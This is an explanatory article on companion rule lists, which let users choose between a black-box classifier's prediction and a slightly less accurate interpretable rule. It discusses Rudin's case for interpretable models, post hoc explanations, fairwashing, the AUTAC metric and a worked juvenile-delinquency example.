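# Companion models: letting users choose between an accurate black-box prediction and a slightly less accurate explained one

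## Two kinds of prediction for the same case

A companion model is a small, readable model that works beside a larger one whose workings nobody can follow. Both models answer the same question about the same case, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. The larger model gives no reasons for its predictions, while the companion shows the rule that produced each of its own but is usually slightly less accurate. The user sees both options and chooses one. Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, proposed this arrangement for people who would otherwise have to use one kind of model for every case.

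### Classifiers, black boxes and rule lists

A binary classifier is a function that takes a row of features describing a case, such as age, income and number of past offences, and returns one of two labels, such as "will repay" or "will default". A learning algorithm builds the classifier from past cases with known outcomes. The classifier's accuracy is the share of new cases it labels correctly.

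A black box is a classifier that gets from features to a label in a way people cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives two possible reasons for this. The function may be too complicated for anyone to understand, or its owner may keep it secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it. Companion models address the problem of complexity, so from here on "black box" means a model that is too complicated to understand. For tabular data, the standard examples are random forests and boosted trees, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. Neural networks are now another example. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report on a neural network for tabular data, compares it with the leading boosted-tree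 systems on a benchmark of 51 datasets.

An interpretable model's own structure shows how it reaches each prediction. Models can be interpretable to different degrees. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a textbook chapter on the field, calls only the very simplest models "entirely interpretable", but notes that a reader can still inspect single rules in a decision list that is too long to understand as a whole.

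The interpretable model that matters most here is the rule list, an ordered series of if-then rules. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give a short one, which their algorithm CORELS found in records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict yes.
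2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.

For everyone else, the model predicts no. That is the complete model, and it is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data.

A rule in a rule list *covers* a case if it is the first rule that the case satisfies. A 19-year-old man with five prior offences satisfies rules 1 and 3, but rule 1 comes first, so it covers him and determines his prediction. A 22-year-old woman with five priors fails rules 1 and 2, so rule 3 covers her. The full reason for a prediction gets longer further down the list, because it includes the fact that no earlier rule applied. Hers is "more than three priors, and neither of the earlier rules applied". The added length is no burden in a list of three rules but might be in a list of fifteen.

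The last line of the rule list, which covers everyone else, can be replaced with a black box. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) reprints an example with three rules on age and prior crimes, followed by a random forest for anyone the rules do not cover. The *transparency* of such a system here means the share of cases that the interpretable part decides. It is 0 for a pure black box and 1 for a rule list alone. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the deferral rate, the share of cases that go to the black box, which is one minus transparency.

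A companion rule list differs from this only in that, when a case satisfies a line's condition, the user can choose either the rule's label or the black box's.

### A rule that decides and a rule that describes

Post hoc explanation is an older way to put a rule next to a black box's prediction, and on a screen it could look exactly like a companion model's rule. A separate method produces the explanation after the black box has made its prediction. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates one such method, LORE, with a 22-year-old who has no job and no car and is refused a loan of 10,000. To explain a decision like this one, LORE generates invented applicants who resemble the real one and queries the black box for a label on each. It then fits a small decision tree to those labels. The branch that contains the real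 applicant becomes the explanation: if the applicant is 25 or under, has no job and requests more than 5,000, the loan is denied. LORE also uses the tree to find changes that would reverse the tree's prediction, such as having a car and a job as a clerk.

Suppose that a companion rule list contained the same rule, word for word. If the loan officer takes the companion's prediction, the bank turns the applicant down for being 25 or under, jobless and asking for more than 5,000, and the rule would give the same answer for every other applicant it covers. LORE's rule describes how a different model, fitted to imitate the black box in that neighbourhood, reaches the same answer. Nobody can trace how the black box itself reached it, and the black box might well approve the next applicant who meets all three conditions.

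Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary, so any explanation worth having must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the user does not know which they are. For this reason, Pan and colleagues deny that their model is an explainer. They built it to compete with the black box and to replace it case by case.

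A companion's rule does not explain the black box's prediction, even when the two models agree. A loan officer who accepts the black box's prediction and then gives the companion's rule as the reason is using the rule as a post hoc explanation. It is probably a bad one, because nobody designed the rule to imitate the black box.

### The credit example

Pan and colleagues introduce their model with the example of a bank that assesses customers' credit. The bank already has an accurate black box, and a companion rule list gives its staff four options. They can use the black box for every customer. They can use one rule for the 40% of cases it covers, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.2%. They can use two rules for 70% of cases, which lowers it by 0.3%. Or they can use the full list for every case, which lowers it by 2.8%.

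These are losses over all customers, including those whose cases the black box still decides, and that hides how uneven the steps are. A rule can change the outcome only for the cases it covers. So the loss that each step adds, divided by the share of cases it moves from the black box to the rules, gives the accuracy lost on those cases alone. Reading the losses as percentage points:

| Share decided by rules | Total loss (points) | Loss added by this step | Loss on the newly explained cases |
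|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 2.8 | 2.5 | 8.3 |

For a bank with a thousand customers, explaining the first 400 decisions adds two mistakes, and explaining the next 300 adds one more. Explaining the last 300 adds twenty-five, which is twenty-five times as many as the previous 300.

The last step loses so much accuracy mostly because the easy cases have already been decided. In many datasets, a large group of cases is so alike that a rule with two conditions does about as well on them as any model could. Companion lists put their most accurate rules first, so they decide that group early. The remaining cases are mixed and have no simple pattern, so the black box's extra complexity improves accuracy there. A list that must decide every case has to use rules for these too.

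A list that Pan and colleagues trained on real data shows the same pattern. It predicts juvenile delinquency from a survey of children's experiences. Its first rule covers 83.7% of the children, and for them the rule and the black box are both 93.3% accurate. The second rule, which predicts delinquency for boys who have tried smoking, covers 6.6% and is right 66.0% of the time, against 69.7% for the black box. The third covers 6.8% and is right 61.8% of the time, against 67.3%. The fourth covers only 2.6% and is right 52.4% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss, against 71.4%. The black box also does much worse on these last three groups than on the first, but its accuracy drops less than that of the rules.

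The nineteen-point gap on the fourth rule probably rests on very few children. The dataset has 4,023 records, and Pan and colleagues tested on a fifth of them at a time. The percentages closely match what one such fifth would produce. If they do come from one, the fourth rule covered 21 children, and the black box classified four more of them correctly. The whole list would then have made nine more mistakes than the black box among some 800 children, with four of those mistakes under the last rule. The direction of the gap is believable, but so few children can't give a reliable estimate of its size.

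*Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) provides better support because it measures accuracy at many levels of transparency instead of four. On the juvenile data, accuracy was slightly higher than the black box's when an interpretable model decided 80% of cases, but fell rapidly when that model decided more. On two of the paper's other datasets, one about coupon offers and one about police stops, accuracy declined steadily from the start as transparency rose. Whether a bank can explain most of its decisions with almost no loss of accuracy therefore depends on its data.

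### Who decides which cases get an explanation

Someone with the bank's choice to make could give any of four answers.

One option is to explain every case by using a single interpretable model and no black box. Rudin is the best-known advocate of this approach. In the example, it means 28 extra mistakes per thousand customers, but Rudin would dispute that the interpretable model has to be that much less accurate. Rudin argues that on tabular data with meaningful features, a carefully built simple model is usually about as accurate as a complicated one, and that people who find a large gap often haven't tried hard enough to close it.

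Another option is to use the black box throughout and explain its predictions afterwards. The bank then makes no extra mistakes, and every customer can have an explanation, though it is never the actual calculation that produced the decision. According to *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026), this is still the prevailing preference, and it rests on the assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) defend the approach without relying on that assumption. In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, they point out that human experts' explanations often fail to match the process behind their judgements, and that we rely on them anyway. An approximate explanation may still help a doctor anticipate how a system will behave.

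With both of these answers, every case is treated the same way, so nobody has to sort cases. The remaining two answers use one model for some cases and the other model for the rest, and they differ in who sorts the cases.

The designer can build a fixed test that sends each case either to the rules or to the black box. Researchers call the result a hybrid model, and *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2018) described an early version. In the credit example, a sensible designer would surely stop at two rules. Of every thousand customers, 700 then get a decision with a reason, 300 get one without a reason, and the bank makes three extra mistakes.

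The user can also choose between the two predictions, as Pan and colleagues propose. Their four scenarios describe staff who settle on one depth in the rule list and stay there, but the mechanism also lets a loan officer use the rule for one customer and the black box for the next, even where the same rule covers both. The system's transparency then depends on the habits of the staff as well as on the model, so no designer can state it in advance. In this example the user is the bank's employee, so the customer, who has perhaps the strongest interest in a reason, does not get to choose.

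These positions involve values, but much of the disagreement is about facts, most importantly how much accuracy an explained prediction loses. If Rudin is right that a good interpretable model usually loses almost none, there is little need for the other three answers. Heile and colleagues, who include Rudin, now make the narrower claim that single well-optimised trees can match black boxes in some settings, mainly where the data are noisy, while a gap remains in others.

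Letting users choose is also useful only if they want the choice and will use it. The companion model adds little if nearly all of them take the more accurate prediction every time. But if they differ widely in how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation, no single trade-off set by a designer can suit them all.

Appropriate reliance means following a prediction when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A reason given with a prediction is useful to a decision-maker largely to the extent that it helps with this. Hatherley and colleagues cite one study in which explanations helped experts overrule a system's errors, and another in which explanations sometimes made people defer to the system more than before. This evidence concerns post hoc explanations, and a companion's rules may not have the same effects.

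Some groups of customers may get explained decisions more often than others. An overall transparency of 70% can mean 90% in one group and 50% in another group of the same size. Jabbar Zare and colleagues found large gaps between demographic groups in hybrid models, chiefly at intermediate levels of transparency, where both parts of the model handle a substantial share of cases. A bank avoids this problem if it treats every case alike, but not necessarily if it stops at two rules or lets its loan officers choose between the predictions, since their choices may also differ by group.

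## The case for using one model throughout

People who would use an interpretable model for every case mostly argue with people who would use an explained black box for every case. But if either side is right, companion models are unnecessary.

### An interpretable model alone

Rudin's argument is about high-stakes decisions such as bail, parole, medical treatment and credit. A post hoc explanation can match a black box's predictions and still misdescribe how it works, because it can use different features. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Both correlate with race in the available data, so a separate model could reproduce many of the predictions with the rule "this person will be arrested because they are black". Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016. It fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race as one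 of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, which may not be true.

Other objections are practical. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current charge is. Judges have to consider that themselves, and Rudin suspects many don't know this. The score also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, and the errors are independent, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file. For a rule list that needs only age, sex and number of past offences, the figure is 3%. These objections apply more to COMPAS than to black boxes in general, because a random forest can also run on three features, and its owner can publish which three.

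Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Rudin's team tried several algorithms on a fixed dataset about New York City's power grid, and they differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the team could read its models, it found errors in the records and false assumptions about them, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. An interpretable model won one of the prizes, and Rudin reports no difference in accuracy between the two approaches on FICO's data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) presents a single decision tree for the same data that is right about 72% of the time, which is similar to the best boosted trees and neural networks.

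Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are.

### Why an accurate simple model often exists

A few successes don't show that a simple model will do well on the next dataset. Rudin also has a general argument. For many datasets, a large number of quite different models are almost equally accurate, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set contains every model of some class whose error is within a small margin of the lowest. If that set is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably contains at least one model that people can understand.

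*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which this holds. The first is that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ of it, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. The second is that the Rashomon set is large enough to contain some complex model and everything within δ of it. The simple model near that complex one is then in the Rashomon set too, so it is almost as accurate as the best complex model. If the set contains several of these regions of radius δ and they don't overlap, each one contains a different simple model.

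This argument depends heavily on the assumption that simple models are nearly as accurate as complex ones. That assumption is more plausible for a tree with a dozen leaves than for a list of three rules. The size of the Rashomon set is also hard to measure for a complicated class of models, though *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* suggests treating similar performance across many different algorithms as an indirect sign that the set is large.

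*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) attributes large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning that cases with identical features can have different outcomes. Suppose that 1,000 loan applicants look the same on paper and 700 of them will repay. No model can do better than predicting that all of them will repay, which is right 70% of the time, and a one-line rule can do that. Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that noise also makes complex models do worse on new cases. Analysts notice this in testing and restrict themselves to a simpler class of models, a larger share of which are about equally good.

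Rudin contrasts such problems with ones that have almost no noise, such as recognising objects in photographs. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, so a more complex model can still improve accuracy, and neural networks dominate these tasks. The argument therefore applies much more to predicting loan defaults and reoffending than to recognising objects in images.

Even where an accurate simple model exists, someone has to find it. CORELS, the algorithm behind the Broward County rule list, looks for the list that minimises

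share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ at 0.01, each extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the true minimum is computationally hard. CART, the standard decision-tree algorithm from 1984, instead uses rules of thumb to add and prune branches. Rudin thinks that Breiman, who helped to invent CART, mistook its limits for those of decision trees in general. She reports that computers can now find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes. But *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets, found that methods that optimise for small models took significantly longer to train.

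Results on particular datasets are less uniform than Rudin's examples. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven tabular datasets by macro F1, which averages performance over the classes and has a maximum of 1. On five, the better of a decision tree and a logistic regression came within 0.05 of the best black box. On the other two, it trailed by 0.10 and 0.19. A better-optimised tree might have narrowed those gaps, although 0.19 is a large difference.

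The loss in accuracy also depends on what counts as interpretable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) modifies a neural network so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes from past cases, and users can see the weights. On 55 datasets, the modified network's accuracy was within 0.2% of the original's. A loan officer could see which past customers counted most towards a prediction, but would not get a rule.

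The Rashomon effect also makes it harder to justify a decision by explaining the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary model among many, and that another training run could produce an equally good model that works quite differently. The paper makes this point about post hoc explanations, but a similar worry applies to rule lists. If the bank could have picked another, equally accurate list that would have approved the loan, then the rule it used explains the refusal accurately but only weakly justifies it.

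### A black box with explanations

Supporters of the opposing policy keep the black box for its accuracy and explain its predictions afterwards. One way is to fit a readable model, called a surrogate, to those predictions. LORE fits a surrogate around a single case. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) describes BETA, which fits one to a whole dataset. BETA starts with the black box's label for every case and a long list of candidate conditions, such as "aged 50 or over" or "female". From these it selects a small set of two-level rules, in which an outer condition picks out a group of people and inner rules give the labels within that group. It favours rules that cover many cases and agree with the black box, and penalises long conditions and overlapping rules. Users can limit the number of rules and choose which features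 define the groups, for example to see how the black box treats smokers.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested BETA on a neural network that diagnosed depression, using records of about 33,000 people. With only five groups, the rules agreed with the network on about 85% of cases. In an online study with 33 participants, people who saw BETA's rules answered 94.5% of questions correctly, compared with 89.2% and 83.7% for two other kinds of rule-based surrogate. But the questions were about what followed from the rules, so a participant could answer one correctly and still be wrong about the network, which disagreed with the rules on about 15% of cases.

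A study from September 2026 offers this side better evidence. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, reasoned that if an explanation really describes how a black box uses its features, one should be able to rebuild the black box's predictions from it. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, splits each prediction into one contribution per feature. Selbæk and Hammer grouped training cases by their value on a feature, averaged the contributions within each group, and joined the averages into a curve. To predict a new case, they read each curve at that case's value and added up the results:

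g(x) = a + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₚ(xₚ)

Here c₁ is the first feature's curve, x₁ is the case's value on that feature, and the constant a sets the average level. They fitted nothing else, so any success must come from the explanation. When they shuffled the values along each curve as a check, the rebuilt predictions became worse than a constant guess.

They did this for four explanation methods, four kinds of black box and 13 real datasets, randomly splitting each dataset into training and test cases 20 times. On the classification datasets, they measured AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (chance is 0.5). For comparison, they fitted an additive model, an interpretable model with the same form as the equation above, directly to the outcomes.

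| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

The other two explanation methods did worse than the linear model. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the interpretable model does lose accuracy here, while the best explanations carry almost as much information about the task as that model does. They think the results are some evidence against Rudin's position but don't settle the dispute, which also involves issues such as whether people can contest a decision.

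These results can also support using one model throughout. The additive model and the predictor rebuilt from SHAP are both sums of one-feature curves, and they score almost the same. The black box does better because it also uses interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, and a sum of one-feature curves can't show those. So a user who keeps the black box gains 0.017 of AUC over the additive model, but the explanation omits the interactions that produce the gain. The SHAP predictor also accounted for only about 80% of the variation in the black box's predictions. The comparison included no optimised trees or rule lists, which Rudin would want to see before accepting that interpretability reduces accuracy.

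### Fairwashing

So far the explanations have been honest attempts. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, consider a company that has an unfair black box and fears an audit. The company could show the auditor a surrogate that closely matches the black box but looks fairer. To demonstrate the danger, they adapted CORELS into an algorithm called LaundryML, which fits rule lists to the black box's labels and minimises

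(1 − β) × share of labels that differ + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

Unfairness here is the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions, and β is the weight on that gap. LaundryML produces many such lists, and the company picks the one that suits it.

A surrogate model can agree closely with a black box and still understate the gap in how it treats different groups. Suppose a black box approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate gives the same answers except that it approves 50 of the rejected women. Its gap is only 10 points, but it still agrees with the black box on 95% of cases.

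Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested the idea on four datasets. They found surrogates that were less than half as unfair as the black box but agreed with it on more than 81% of cases in the COMPAS data and at least 90% in the other three datasets. The COMPAS result is the most worrying because the surrogates hid a large gap: the black boxes' rates of positive predictions for African-American and Caucasian defendants differed by 24 to 28 points. In the credit-card data, the gap between men and women was only two or three points. The surrogates also agreed about as well with the black box on people outside the group they were built for, and with other black boxes. An auditor who checks only how well the explanation matches the predictions is therefore unlikely to detect the fairwashing.

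An interpretable model that makes every decision prevents fairwashing, because an auditor reads the same rules that determine the decisions. A companion model offers less protection, because a company could show the auditor the companion's rules while its staff mostly took the black box's predictions. Hara, one of the companion model's designers, also co-wrote both fairwashing papers.

### Whether people understand interpretable models better

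In 2022, Bell and co-authors compared interpretable models with black boxes in two real policy settings and found that the interpretable models were no easier for people to understand. Both sides usually assume that people understand a small tree or a linear model better. The tests measured whether people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important feature, and how well they felt they understood the model. Bell and co-authors also found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They suggested that these results arose because interpretable models have weaknesses of their own as explanations, and because extra information about a model can confuse people.

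In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz discuss this study alongside similar ones and urge caution. Participants in these studies are typically online workers or students who have little at stake and have never used the model, so some of their confusion might wear off with practice. The finding also doesn't affect Rudin's point about faithfulness, since people can easily understand an explanation that is wrong.

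### Accuracy first in medicine

Philosophers have argued about the same choice in medicine, where a wrong prediction can kill. Alex John London holds that accuracy should come first. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor can explain it. Choosing a less accurate model puts them at risk, and London considers a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of some benefit that makes up for that risk.

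Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that accuracy in testing is not the same as benefit to patients. A prediction helps only if a doctor responds to it sensibly, and people are more likely to reject an algorithm's advice, even good advice, when they can't see how it works. Doctors also differ in what they want from a system. In one study the paper cites, some pathologists wanted it only to point out suspicious areas of an image for them to judge, which didn't require it to be very accurate. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard conclude that a blanket preference for accuracy may also be a lethal prejudice. They were sceptical that post hoc explanations could solve the problem, though Hatherley seems to have softened that view by the time of the 2025 defence of such explanations.

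Doctors could see that aspirin relieved pain, whereas Hatherley and colleagues noted in 2023 that even the most accurate medical AI systems lacked evidence of better outcomes for patients. The aspirin comparison therefore arguably helps their side. But their case depends on how doctors behave. If doctors follow a black box as readily as an interpretable model, or follow an interpretable model just as readily when it is wrong, interpretable models lose most of their advantage.

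Grote and Buchholz think this dispute can often be settled without appealing to moral values. They know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, and they argue that specifying the task well removes the dilemma. The data on reoffending suit a simple model, so courts can have both. AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures are hypotheses that scientists can test by experiment, so accuracy clearly matters more there. They add that Rudin's solution needs structured data with meaningful features, while machine learning brings its largest benefits with other kinds of data.

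### Easy and hard cases

Grote and Buchholz would choose one model for each task. Researchers who pair models, such as Pan and colleagues, object that a single task contains both easy and hard cases, and using one model throughout treats them all the same. In the bank example, a rule list used for everyone makes most of its extra mistakes on the hardest cases. If the bank uses a black box for everyone instead, it gives up readable rules on the easy cases, where they are almost as accurate.

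In *Mixtures of Transparent Local Models*, Diaby, Duchesne and Marchand (2026) start from a similar observation but reach a conclusion closer to Rudin's. In one of their examples, only a complicated curve fits the data as a whole, but a constant or a straight line is enough within each of seven regions. They therefore use a separate simple model for each region and no black box. This works well as long as each region has a simple pattern, but the bank's hardest cases may not have one.

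The argument from noise also applies to parts of a dataset. In a group whose outcomes are mostly chance, a short rule predicts as well as any other model, while another group in the same data may have a detailed pattern that only the black box captures. Rudin could answer that a well-optimised model would leave few such groups, but that would have to be measured. If a regulator applied Rudin's proposed mandate to groups of cases instead of whole tasks, it would forbid the black box wherever a rule does equally well and permit it for the rest, which is roughly how a hybrid model divides cases.

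## The case for letting the user choose

The designer of a hybrid model has to decide in advance which cases count as easy. Pan and colleagues leave that decision to the user. They therefore have to train their companion rule list (CRL) without knowing how often users will choose its rules, and they designed their training method mainly to address that problem.

### What the user gets

A CRL starts from a black box that already exists. Training the companion doesn't alter the black box and needs only its predictions, so a bank could add a companion to a classifier it had bought from another company. If f(x) is the black box's prediction for a case x, a list of M rules has this form:

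1. If x satisfies condition 1, predict z₁ or f(x).
2. Otherwise, if x satisfies condition 2, predict z₂ or f(x).
3. Continue in the same way to condition M.

Each z is a fixed label, such as "will repay". A user who rejects a rule's label gets the black box's prediction, not the label of a later rule. If a case satisfies none of the rules' conditions, only the black box's prediction is available.

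The rules are trained on the actual outcomes of past cases, whereas a surrogate such as LORE or BETA is trained on the black box's labels. This can change which rules are chosen. Suppose a black box is right about 90 of 100 applicants. One short rule list agrees with it on 95 of them, and the black box is right about the other five. Another list agrees with it on only 85, but is right about eight of the other 15. The first list is the better surrogate because it agrees with the black box more often, but the second is the better companion because it is right about 91 applicants rather than 85. Pan and colleagues want their rules to compete with the black box, so they don't penalise a rule for contradicting it.

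Pan and colleagues leave the choice to the user because they think the designer lacks the information to make it. How much accuracy someone would give up for an explanation depends on the person, the task, and sometimes the details of the case. In the fields they have in mind, a person usually makes the final decision anyway. Preferences also varied widely among the 154 people they surveyed.

Differences between people are a reason to let each user choose how far down the list to go. Letting the same user choose again for every case makes sense only if the value of an explanation also varies from case to case, which it probably does. A loan officer may need a reason for a customer who is likely to appeal, but hardly need one for a customer who is about to be approved. The drawback is that two officers could treat identical customers differently, and neither the rules nor the black box would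 account for the difference.

### One score for every level of transparency

Pan and colleagues don't know what share of cases a user will want rules for, so they assume only that a user prefers higher accuracy at any given share, or level of transparency. They call this the maximum accuracy principle. The ideal list of rules would be the most accurate at every level, but often one list is better at 40% and another at 90%, so they compare lists by their average accuracy over all levels.

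Let Tₘ be the share of cases the first m rules cover. Let Aₘ be the overall accuracy when those rules decide the cases they cover and the black box decides the rest. T₀ is zero, and A₀ is the accuracy of the black box alone. Each value of m gives one point on a graph of accuracy (Aₘ) against transparency (Tₘ). Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, describe these points as separate hybrid models that share one list, with the black box inserted after the first rule, the second rule and so on.

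An average over all levels also needs values between the points. In the credit example, one rule covers 40% of customers and two rules cover 70%, so no whole number of rules gives 55%. Pan and colleagues fill the gaps with an imaginary user who sometimes chooses at random. To reach a transparency t between Tₘ₋₁ and Tₘ, this user always accepts the first m − 1 rules. For each case under rule m, the user accepts the rule with probability

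q = (t − Tₘ₋₁) / (Tₘ − Tₘ₋₁)

and takes the black box's prediction otherwise. At 55%, q is one half, so half the customers under the second rule get its label. Expected transparency is 40% + ½ × 30% = 55%. Expected accuracy is also halfway between the two points, because the random choice has nothing to do with the customer. The bank loses 0.2 percentage points with one rule and 0.3 with two, so at 55% it loses 0.25.

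The curve is therefore a series of straight lines, and the area under each line is a trapezoid: its width multiplied by its average height. Adding the trapezoids gives the area under the transparency–accuracy trade-off curve, or AUTAC:

AUTAC = ½ Σ (Aₘ + Aₘ₋₁)(Tₘ − Tₘ₋₁)

For the bank's three-step list, AUTAC is 0.58 points below the black box's accuracy. The last 30% of customers account for 0.465 points of that gap.

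Rearranging the sum shows how much each rule contributes. For a list that covers every case,

AUTAC = A₀ − Σ wₘ gₘ uₘ

Here wₘ is the share of cases that rule m covers, and gₘ is how far its accuracy on them falls below the black box's. The weight uₘ equals 1 − (Tₘ₋₁ + Tₘ)/2, which is how often the rule is in use, averaged over all levels of transparency. In the bank's list, the weights are 0.8, 0.45 and 0.15, so a mistake that the first rule adds lowers the score more than five times as much as one that the last step adds.

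Rules should therefore be ordered by how much less accurate they are than the black box, with the smallest gap first. Pan and colleagues describe their lists as having rules of decreasing accuracy, which often, but not always, gives the same order. For example, a rule that is right 66% of the time should come before one that is right 90% of the time if the black box is also right on 66% of the first rule's cases but on 99% of the second's.

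For training, Pan and colleagues estimate each Tₘ and Aₘ by counting cases in the data, and then maximise

AUTAC − αM

The second term keeps the list short enough to read. If α is 0.001, an extra rule has to raise AUTAC by more than 0.001 to be worth adding.

### The juvenile list worked through

The list for predicting juvenile delinquency shows what a user can miss by looking only at a high score. As printed, its first rule predicts no delinquency for children who have been attacked with a weapon and whose friends have never broken into a vehicle or building. "Have been attacked" is probably a misprint for "have not been attacked", since the rule covers 84% of the children. The second rule concerns boys who have tried smoking. The third predicts no delinquency for children who haven't used hard drugs and whose friends haven't misused prescription drugs. The fourth predicts delinquency for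 children who have witnessed violence and whose friends drink.

To find the accuracy lost at each step, multiply the share of children that the rule covers by the gap between the two accuracies:

| Rule | Share covered | Transparency so far | Rule's accuracy | Black box's accuracy | Loss added (points) | Total loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 0 | 0 |
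| 2 | 6.6% | 90.3% | 66.0% | 69.7% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 6.8% | 97.1% | 61.8% | 67.3% | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 2.6% | 99.7% | 52.4% | 71.4% | 0.49 | 1.11 |

The black box predicts correctly for 89.4% of the children whom the rules cover. With that accuracy as A₀, the four trapezoids have areas of 0.7482, 0.0589, 0.0605 and 0.0230, which sum to 0.891. No rule covers the other 0.3% of children, so scaling the sum up to the whole range gives an AUTAC of about 0.893, compared with 0.894 for a list that never did worse than the black box.

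So the list looks nearly perfect, even though it is 19 points less accurate than the black box for the children under the last rule. That gap lowers AUTAC by only about 0.00006, because the group is small and its rule, being last, is used only at the highest levels of transparency.

The formula also explains why such a poor rule is in the list. As Pan and colleagues write it, the sum stops at the last rule, so any transparency that the list can't reach adds nothing to the score. Adding the fourth rule therefore raises AUTAC by 0.023. A rule that was wrong about all of these children would have raised it by almost the same amount. The penalty on length would not have kept the rule out either, because the largest α that Pan and colleagues tried was 0.01.

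A user who wants to stop after three rules can ignore the fourth. But a rule may be in the list without working well, so users need to see each rule's accuracy next to the black box's accuracy on the same group. They could not spot a weak rule from the overall figures, since the complete list is only 1.1 points less accurate than the black box.

### How the search finds a list

Finding the list with the highest score means choosing from an enormous number of combinations, so Pan and colleagues use a heuristic search. They first turn every feature into yes-or-no conditions, splitting numerical features such as age into ranges. The juvenile data has 55 features, which become 315 conditions, and these can form more than 49,000 different pairs. The search then works as follows:

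1. An algorithm called FP-Growth finds combinations of up to two conditions that often occur together. It keeps those that hold for at least 5% of cases, and these become the pool of candidate rules, some predicting yes and others no.
2. The search begins with a list of three rules from the pool.
3. At each step, it makes one of four changes, chosen at random with equal probability: add a rule from the pool at a random position, remove a rule, swap two rules, or replace a rule with one from the pool.
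4. It computes the score of the new list. If the score is higher, the new list replaces the current one. If it is lower, the new list may still replace it, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.
5. After 50,000 steps, the search returns the best list it has found.

The 5% minimum applies to a rule on its own, before other rules have taken some of its cases. This is how the fourth juvenile rule can cover only 2.6% of children.

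Accepting some worse lists, a technique called simulated annealing, helps the search to escape from a list that no single change can improve. At step n, the probability of accepting a change that lowers the score by d is

exp(−d × log₂(1 + n) / 0.001)

The probability of accepting a change that lowers the score by 0.001 is 37% at the first step, about 2% at step 15 and roughly 1 in 22,000 at step 1,023. The search therefore soon stops accepting noticeably harmful changes, and spends most of its 50,000 steps making improvements or moving between lists with almost equal scores.

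Pan and colleagues repeat the search with seven values of α, from 0.0001 to 0.01, and keep the one that gives the highest AUTAC on the training data with a list of fewer than 20 rules. This weakens the penalty on length, because a small α generally allows longer lists with higher AUTAC. The limit of 20 may then be the main thing keeping lists readable, and it still allows 19 rules, which is a lot to read.

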